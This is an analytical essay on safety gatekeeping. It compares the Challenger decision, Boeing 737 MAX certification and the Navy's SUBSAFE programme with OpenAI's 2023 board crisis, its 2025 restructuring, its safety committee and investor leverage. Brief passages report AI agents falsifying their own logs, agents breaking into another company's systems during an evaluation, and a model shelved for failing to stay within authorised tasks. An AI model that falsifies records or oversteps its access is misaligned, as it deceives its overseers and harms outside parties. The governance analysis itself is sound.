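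Senior officials had little chance of noticing, because the shuttle had 60 million parts and they depended on what the specialists for each part told them. In July 1985, after inspectors found that a primary seal had failed on an earlier flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The Rogers Commission found that Mulloy had the power to waive this constraint and did so for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint.

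Vaughan thinks schedule pressure affected people before they consciously weighed safety against delay, because it made a long halt for more tests seem out of the question. Her theory is convincing about the years before the accident, when engineers and managers agreed to keep flying. It is less convincing about the final night, because by then the engineers had recognised that conditions were abnormal and had said so. The customer's displeasure seems to have mattered more that night. Even so, according to Vaughan, only one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference fearing a catastrophe, while the others expected further damage.

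How to prevent the next accident depends on which explanation is right. The threat of punishment might deter managers who know they are risking lives, but it won't deter managers who believe the joint is safe. Those managers need someone to show them that they are wrong, and the data to do this already existed. After the accident, two investigators compared temperature with booster damage across every launch and found a clear relationship. Thiokol's engineers had only an afternoon and evening to prepare, and they never made that comparison. Of the four conditions a gatekeeper needs, the engineers most obviously lacked time, and their company lacked independence from NASA.

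### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

Boeing employees did part of the regulator's work on the 737 MAX, a passenger jet that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts that a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157.

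US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing hired and paid these people, but they approved designs and tests on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegates this work because it doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, and because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone. But an employee who delays an approval for the FAA also delays their own employer. Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, while it was still working to certify the MAX. A large minority said they had perceived undue pressure, and many worried about what would happen if they reported it.

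The crashes involved software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing first designed the software for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to lower speeds and made it more powerful. The FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn didn't know about this change, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. A jury later acquitted the only one of them who stood trial.

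Congress investigated for 18 months. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers, and very poor oversight by the FAA. One of its themes was "conflicted representation", the divided loyalty of Boeing employees who act for the FAA. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the report's finding that everyone at Boeing who worked on the programme could see the schedule pressure.

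Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly notes that the committee's Republicans called it partisan. Boeing's admission, less than four months later, supports the charge that it withheld information from the FAA. It is harder to establish how much schedule pressure changed any particular technical decision, since few people record it as a reason for approving something.

The FAA had the authority to stop the 737 MAX throughout. It could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it certified it without knowing what the software could do. After the first crash, the FAA knew much more and could have grounded the MAX. Instead it ordered new instructions for pilots, and it grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

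### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine certification system, SUBSAFE, has a much better record. The Navy set it up in 1963, after the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a test dive that April, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and flooded the engine room, and that the crew couldn't empty the ballast tanks quickly enough to surface. SUBSAFE covers only what a submarine needs to keep water out and to surface if water gets in.

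SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule but can't relax a safety requirement alone. A separate engineering authority sets the requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. A third group audits the shipyards and checks that everyone has followed the requirements. Builders have to supply measurements and test records for each critical part. If the record for a weld is missing, the Navy doesn't accept the weld, even if it looks sound.

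Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not completed SUBSAFE certification. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine at sea. Better designs probably explain part of this improvement. SUBSAFE depends on honest records, but a metallurgist at one supplier falsified strength tests on submarine hull steel for decades before her employer found out.

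NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after years of treating foam that hit the shuttle during launch as a maintenance problem. The board that investigated the accident compared NASA with SUBSAFE and found that NASA waived its safety requirements more easily.

### Why the Navy's system held, and how far it applies to AI

Thiokol and the FAA both had the formal power to refuse, so that power doesn't distinguish the two failures from the Navy's submarine programme, which succeeded. One difference is that Mulloy, who was responsible for the boosters, could also waive the constraint on launching them, whereas a submarine's programme manager can't make an exception without the agreement of engineers who aren't responsible for the schedule. Another is the burden of proof. Missing safety evidence is enough to stop a submarine, but on the night before the Challenger launch it counted against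 the people who wanted to wait. The Navy also doesn't lose customers to a rival when a submarine is late, an advantage that rules can't provide.

An AI company could copy much of this by giving the power to waive a safety requirement to someone with no responsibility for the release date, and by requiring the team that built a model to show that it is safe. Showing that a model is safe is much harder than showing that a submarine is. Engineers understand why pipes burst, and can calculate how strong a weld must be at a given depth. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for an AI model, so an AI company that adopted the Navy's rule would first have to choose a standard of evidence strict enough to protect people but not so strict that it could never release anything.

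AI systems may also respond to being inspected, which pipes and O-rings don't. MCAS moved the aircraft without a command from the pilots, but it followed a fixed rule that engineers could have tested. AI agents can act in ways their developers didn't plan, as the OpenAI agents did when they falsified their own logs. AI companies have also missed warning signs for the same ordinary human reasons as NASA. But unlike a SUBSAFE inspector, an inspector of AI may have to worry about the system falsifying records as well as people doing so.

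## OpenAI's board: the dismissal of 2023 and the restructuring of 2025

Thiokol depended on NASA for business, and the Boeing employees who approved designs for the FAA depended on Boeing for their salaries. OpenAI's founders tried to avoid this kind of dependence by giving control of the company to directors whom its investors could not elect or remove. In November 2023 those directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

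### A company without voting investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donations couldn't pay for enough computing power, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could accept investment. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. The deal capped Microsoft's share of future profits at 100 times its initial investment and gave it no seat on the nonprofit's board. Profits above the investors' caps would go to the nonprofit.

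The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. The directors controlled the subsidiary, and their legal duty was to the mission. OpenAI told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors would have had no vote if the directors had withdrawn a profitable product for the sake of the mission. The nonprofit was also supposed to govern AGI if OpenAI built it.

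By the autumn of 2023 the board had only six members, because three directors had left earlier that year and the rest couldn't agree on replacements. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Four votes made a majority, so Sutskever and the three outside directors could dismiss Altman.

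### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever asked Altman to join a video call, on which the board told him he was dismissed. The board said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chair and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed him.

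On Saturday, investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with wrongdoing or with the company's safety, security or finances. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Employees therefore knew that the directors no longer trusted Altman, but could not judge whether the directors were right. The directors also approached Anthropic about a merger, but no merger took place.

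Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's office on Sunday to negotiate their return, with support from Murati and other executives. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter to the board, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 500 of about 770 employees had signed by the time it was published, and the number soon passed 700. Sutskever also signed, and said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

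Many of the signers also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Reuters reported on Monday that some investors were considering suing the board.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up the following year. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

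### Legal power and practical power

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to concerns about safety or the pace of development. The full findings remain private.

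The directors also had the legal power to keep refusing. No shareholder could vote them out, and a lawsuit would have taken months or years. Toner had told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission, and Sutskever later confirmed under oath that she had said this. Her reading was reasonable, because the mission was to benefit humanity rather than the company.

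But collapse probably wouldn't have stopped the work. The employees could have continued it at Microsoft, which already had contractual rights to much of OpenAI's technology. The directors would have kept control of an organisation with few staff, while the research moved to a company with an ordinary board and without OpenAI's mission. The directors could legally dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't make the staff work for his replacement or stop a larger company from hiring them.

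Investors contributed to this result without having a vote. Board Agenda says the board came under pressure from shareholders, including Microsoft. Microsoft's job offer was probably more important than any threat to sue, because it removed much of the risk for employees who wanted to leave. Without it, more than 700 people would have had to find new jobs or start a company. Many might have done so, since AI researchers were in great demand, but they would have been less able to stay together.

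The episode is weaker evidence about what happens when a board tries to halt a dangerous model. The directors tried to replace a popular leader, not to stop a training run or delay a release. That gave employees a personal reason to resist, which they might not have if a board delayed a product by two months. But a board that wanted to halt AI development for years would threaten everyone's job and shares, and could expect at least as much resistance.

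### Was the design at fault, or the directors?

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies corporate governance, argues in a *Harvard Business Review* article on the episode that a company serious about its social purpose has to limit the power of both investors and executives, according to Board Agenda's summary. OpenAI's design limited investors' power much more thoroughly than executives'. It gave investors no vote, but no rule about shares could take away the staff's loyalty to Altman.

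Tallarita's second lesson concerns what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", the tendency of profit to displace a company's social aims. A buyer who cares only about profit can usually pay more for a company than one who intends to give up some profit for a social goal, so the first kind of buyer tends to gain control. Tallarita says nobody has yet designed a company that reliably prevents this. At OpenAI, a competitor could offer to hire the employees instead of buying the company.

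Tallarita also thinks directors need more than independence from investors and executives. A director with no financial interest in the company may have no strong reason to pursue its social goal either, so Tallarita suggests incentives tied to that goal and outside scrutiny of the board's decisions. Another possibility is to make safety profitable, so that directors don't have to choose between safety and profit. This might work for a chatbot that loses customers when it behaves badly. It is less promising for a disaster that would mostly harm people who aren't customers, since the company would gain little from preventing it.

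Tallarita's last lesson is that AI companies should choose directors with enough "cognitive distance", meaning differences between how developers and outsiders see the risks. He thought the old board might have had too many AI experts and the new one might have too many conventional business people. He concludes that corporate governance can help for a while but can't replace government regulation of catastrophic risks, because once AI is uncontrollable it will be too late for a board to switch it off.

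Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that voluntary arrangements are too weak. He proposes a new legal category of AI company, adapted from the German system of two boards. One board would manage the company and the other would oversee its technology, with mandatory checkpoints during development. A law like this would make it harder for a company to abandon its oversight board under pressure. It wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's employees from leaving, but if every competitor had to accept the same checkpoints, leaving would do less to help them avoid oversight.

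A different explanation is that the directors had enough power and used it badly. WilmerHale found that they acted on a shortened timetable, didn't warn key people, didn't investigate fully, and didn't give Altman a chance to respond. They had no permanent successor ready. They also explained almost nothing during the five days when they most needed to, so employees heard mainly from people who wanted Altman back.

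Sutskever's sworn pretrial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, given in October 2025, supports much of this. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Murati, and he hadn't checked important claims with the other people involved. He had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was no longer friendly with Altman. Looking back, he thought the process had been rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

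Toner defended the secrecy in a podcast interview in May 2024, saying the directors believed Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plan. She also said the board found out about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that the outside review had found no safety concerns behind the dismissal. Both accounts can be true, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety may dismiss him for dishonesty before they know whether any particular product is dangerous.

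Better preparation would probably have helped. If the directors had published a few documented examples on the Friday, some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter, and a respected successor might have persuaded some researchers to stay. But the directors could not easily have consulted employees and Microsoft in advance without alerting Altman, and the share sale and the job offer would still have given the staff strong reasons to side with him. The directors' mistakes may explain why they lost so quickly and completely, but it is much less clear that a competent board would have won.

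### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a for-profit business. Ruwitch (2026) reports that Musk wanted both men removed and the for-profit company dismantled, and wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. If he had won, a court might have removed Altman, which the directors had tried and failed to do in 2023.

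OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for about two hours in May 2026 and found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. Jurors therefore never considered whether the founders had broken promises or misused Musk's donations, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI had kept to its mission, or whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. The public still learned more about OpenAI from the lawsuit, because its directors testified under oath, including about how they had used their power since 2023.

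### The restructuring of October 2025

Capped returns had made it harder to raise money. The Conversation reports that in late 2024 investors provided $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company, without caps on profits. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself, while the nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health and education.

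The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and so could challenge the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a charity, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, and it completed a revised restructuring that October.

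Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the first proposal and the result. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by former OpenAI employees and public-interest lawyers who had urged the attorneys general to block the plan. Its main comparisons are:

| | Before the restructuring | Proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
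| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| What is its financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
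| Does it govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public would benefit from caution. The 26% stake already gives the Foundation some interest in the company's growth, but a long delay could also cost it the extra shares if the company missed the deadline.

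Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but shareholders can also remove them with a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's own shares make such a vote harder to win. This arrangement gives the Foundation less control than it had before 2025, when investors were excluded entirely, but much more than it would have had with the ordinary minority stake that OpenAI first offered.

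The attorneys general set further conditions. When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Most directors must be independent of management, though the board judges who qualifies. OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a reduction in its special voting rights, and must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. It must also keep its charter, in which it promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

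Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, defended the agreement in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), saying it requires OpenAI to put safety first while remaining a global innovator. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune (2025) that his office had won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and wouldn't oppose the plan in court. Robert Weissman, a leader of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

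The nonprofit's directors tried to impose their judgement with the November 2023 dismissal, but they failed, and their replacements have since agreed to give up much of the nonprofit's authority. The dismissal is therefore weaker evidence against Weissman's view than it might seem. Not For Private Gain takes a middle position, saying that the restructuring plainly doesn't advance the charitable mission but is a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

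### The power to halt a release

The Foundation exercises its authority over safety mainly through a Safety and Security Committee. The first version of the committee, in mid-2024, included Altman and could only make recommendations. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI reorganised it that September, leaving Altman out and giving it the power to delay a release. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

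The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) lets the committee require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do this even when a model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's rules, so managers can't overrule it by pointing out that the model passed its tests. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions relating to safety and security.

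On paper, this gives the committee authority to stop releases. The agreement is less clear about earlier stages. It lets the committee oversee the safety of model development, but halting a release is the strongest measure it names. The approval right might also let the committee stop a training run or the internal use of a model, depending on which actions count as relating to safety and security. OpenAI hasn't published the contract or the 2024 board decision that defines the committee's powers. This uncertainty matters because a model can cause serious harm before anyone proposes to release it.

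The committee's remit extends beyond catastrophes. Kolter said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which could include a chatbot that damages its users' mental health.

As chair, Kolter can't sit on the company's board, but he can observe all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. This gives him independence and access that Toner and McCauley would probably have wanted, although he still depends on what the company tells its own board. The Foundation can appoint and dismiss the company's directors, but when the restructuring took effect, everyone on its board except Kolter was also a director of the company, and people are unlikely to dismiss themselves. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain,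 welcomed the committee's power to halt releases but thought this overlap seriously weakened the Foundation's power over directors.

Shareholders can't use their votes on the company's board to remove committee members from the Foundation. But the Foundation's board can presumably replace them, and most of that board's members also have duties to the company. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't require similar notice before a change in the committee's members.

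### How the committee has used its power

The best public evidence comes from Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026, which Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes in a review of OpenAI's compliance. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its questions or requests for more data had delayed models before the final review many other times. He said nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority.

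This is better evidence than a written rule that nobody has ever used. But Kolter didn't publicly identify the models or explain the reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee prevented a serious danger or asked for another week of tests. OpenAI's managers may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it has only asked for delays they could easily accept. There is no public record of the committee halting a release against the chief executive's wishes, so outsiders don't know whether it could make a decision he opposes and have it last, which the board of 2023 failed to do.

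In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing OpenAI's review of the incident. Not For Private Gain points out that this doesn't show what role the committee had beforehand. Nobody has disclosed whether staff told the committee about earlier warning signs, or whether it approved the company's decision to continue the evaluations.

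The committee's members also work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he wasn't necessarily denying the committee's authority. But without their own staff, part-time directors have to rely on the company's tests and summaries.

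In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and to the committee. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he will also observe the company's board without a vote. About six weeks before the deadline, his appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards.

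In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He asked the public to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee's two formal requests for delay don't yet meet that standard.

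Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model hadn't met the company's standards for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain's explanation doesn't establish whether the committee required the decision, approved it or simply heard about it. OpenAI is also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the sale.

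## Investors as gatekeepers: contracts, votes and committed money

An investor can influence an AI company without a vote on its board. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the directors dismissed Altman, but its offer of jobs to the staff did a lot to bring him back. Investors can also write conditions into a contract or decline to provide more money, and shareholders of listed companies can put proposals to the annual meeting. Investors could in principle use any of these tools to stop a dangerous model, but so far they have mostly used them to protect their returns.

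### Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI

The best-known term in these contracts limited Microsoft's rights. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The licence wouldn't cover AGI, so the nonprofit could in theory withhold its most powerful system from its largest investor.

To apply this term, the companies had to agree on what counted as AGI, and OpenAI's own definition was too vague for a commercial contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement used a financial test. OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were due, about $100 billion in total. A system capable of escaping human control could still have failed this test because it couldn't make enough money.

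In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim (OpenAI, 2025). This was sensible because OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft could gain by denying it. But the panel would only have judged how capable a system was, and it had no power to stop anyone from training or releasing one. Its decision would mainly have determined when OpenAI could stop sharing revenue and research methods with Microsoft. The same agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement didn't define.

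Six months later, the companies changed the terms again. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) take this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force, so the clause never kept a system from Microsoft.

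Another term let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI, which could have made OpenAI less safe. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI in 2019, had made the charter's promise to help any rival that came close to AGI before OpenAI his top safety demand in the negotiations with Microsoft. He found that someone had added the veto as the deal was closing, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted in *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". He also said that Altman denied the provision existed until a colleague confirmed it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

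Tech Brew likewise describes the provision as a veto over the charter's promise. That may slightly overstate Microsoft's power, because OpenAI could help a rival without merging with it. But a merger would be the most complete way to keep the promise, and Microsoft could have blocked one for purely commercial reasons. OpenAI's announcements of the 2025 and 2026 agreements don't mention the veto, so outsiders can't tell whether it still applies.

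### The Deployment Safety Board

The two companies also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models. Microsoft says they established its processes in 2021, before any law required them. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft says the board reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4.

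In 2022, however, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises The New Yorker's finding that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. The users didn't know they were trying a new model, and Semafor noted in 2023 that Microsoft hadn't initially told the public about the test either.

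Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified about the test in Musk's lawsuit. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she didn't think this model posed a huge risk, but objected because she thought the companies needed to get used to following their safety rules before models became more powerful.

OpenAI's directors learned about the test by accident, when an employee took Tasha McCauley aside as she left a board meeting. Altman had briefed them for many hours without mentioning it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in the same winter Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner later found it had approved only one. TechCrunch lists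 the Indian test among the concerns that led the directors to dismiss Altman.

The joint board apparently hadn't approved the other two enhancements, so it didn't automatically approve everything. But Microsoft already had a copy of the model and a search engine to run it on, so it could act without the board's approval. The board also wasn't independent, since it belonged to two companies that both wanted to sell the model. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored". The review would have been harder to skip if OpenAI had withheld each model from Microsoft until the board approved it.

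The joint board's current role is unclear. When OpenAI described its reviews in November 2026, it named its own Safety Advisory Group and the OpenAI Foundation's committee as the bodies that may review or oversee its decisions.

Microsoft was more careful with Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. It had planned to offer the model to its cloud customers in 2025, but its testers reported "ugly" safety findings. Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, reports that Microsoft then gave access only to selected customers instead of launching it fully. Microsoft limited distribution for safety reasons, but as a distributor it could control only sales through its own service, and xAI remained free to offer Grok 4 elsewhere.

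### What shareholders can win by voting

Shareholders of a listed company can ask the annual meeting to vote on a proposal. In the United States most such proposals are advisory, so directors may ignore even one that wins a majority. In 2024, shareholders voted on AI at all four of the largest listed companies in the field. These were some of the main results, in approximate figures:

| Company and date | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour | Could the founders defeat it alone? |
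|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI | 10% | No |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 17% | Yes |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 18% | Yes |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how it obtains data to train AI | 36% | No |

These proposals asked for reports and better oversight, and none was mainly about loss of control. Even if they had passed and the directors had obeyed them, they would not have stopped a model.

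Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, can defeat any ordinary proposal because his shares carry extra votes. The company has about 2.2 billion shares with one vote each and about 345 million with ten votes each, and he controls almost all of the ten-vote shares. These make up less than 14% of the shares but carry 61% of the votes (3.45 billion of 5.65 billion), so a proposal backed by every other shareholder would get only about 39%.

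This makes Meta's results look more lopsided than outside shareholders' opinion is. Suppose the owners of three-quarters of the ordinary shares vote on a proposal. They cast 1.65 billion votes, and Zuckerberg casts 3.45 billion against it. If the proposal gets 17% of the total, that is about 870 million votes, slightly more than half of those Zuckerberg doesn't control.

Alphabet has a similar structure. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes through shares that also carry ten votes each. Anthropic has gone further. According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus (the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public), a single share gives its founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest investors, receive shares without voting rights.

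Every share carries one vote at Amazon and Microsoft, so founders' votes don't explain the results there. Outside investors could have passed those proposals, but most chose not to. Some may have thought the companies already did enough, and others may not have wanted to interfere with management over something that hadn't yet hurt their returns.

### Money that investors can still withhold

Investors in young companies usually pay for a year or two of work, see what the company has achieved, and then decide whether to pay for more. If they demanded evidence of safety before each new round of funding, a company that couldn't supply it would run out of money. This could work quite well as a form of control, because the investors would decide before the company could pay for the next, more dangerous model.

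The best-documented condition on OpenAI's funding comes from the 2024 round, when investors required the company to remove its caps on profit. OpenAI did so, and The Conversation reports that the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring. Investors were able to change OpenAI's structure because they could withhold money, and they could presumably require safety tests in the same way.

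There is no public record of a lender, insurer or fund refusing money to a frontier AI company on safety grounds, or making money conditional on a particular safety measure. Private contracts might contain such conditions, but nobody has shown that one changed what a company trained or released.

Lenders may be especially unlikely to ask for a pause. A lender mainly wants the loan repaid with interest and doesn't share in any further profit, so lenders are more cautious than shareholders about bankruptcy, which a long pause could cause. Thezvi notes that Anthropic's bonds are already rated one notch below investment grade, which means rating agencies see a significant risk of default. A lender worried about that might prefer the company to release its next model and earn revenue.

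Insurers could have more reason to demand precautions, since they pay for accidents. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Excluding those claims protects the insurers, but it doesn't give AI companies a way to get cover by taking precautions. An insurer that offered cover only after inspecting a company's safeguards would have more influence, at least over accidents it could afford to pay for. No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so premiums can't fully reflect the danger of one.

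### Money already promised

Staged funding gives investors repeated chances to refuse, but a long contract for computing power takes many of those chances away. Suppose a company expects to spend $100 billion on computing for a new model and to earn $120 billion from it. Before signing the contract, it can cancel the model and give up $20 billion of expected profit. If it signs a contract it can't cancel, it must pay the $100 billion either way, so canceling the model would mean giving up the full $120 billion. Signing makes refusing to build the model six times as expensive without changing how dangerous the model is.

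The company could recover some of this by using the computers for something else, such as serving existing customers or testing safeguards. But if it bought much more computing power than its current products need, it has a strong reason to build something that uses the excess.

Anthropic has made roughly $800 billion of such commitments, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus. Thezvi also quotes a Wall Street Journal report of cloud computing agreements worth around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. They include $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, which Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage". The two totals probably count different agreements.

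Even the lower total is large compared with Anthropic's revenue. Spread evenly, it comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. If revenue stopped growing, computing would take between two-thirds and nearly all of it, before staff and other expenses. Payments may start lower and rise later, but that would make Anthropic even more dependent on future growth.

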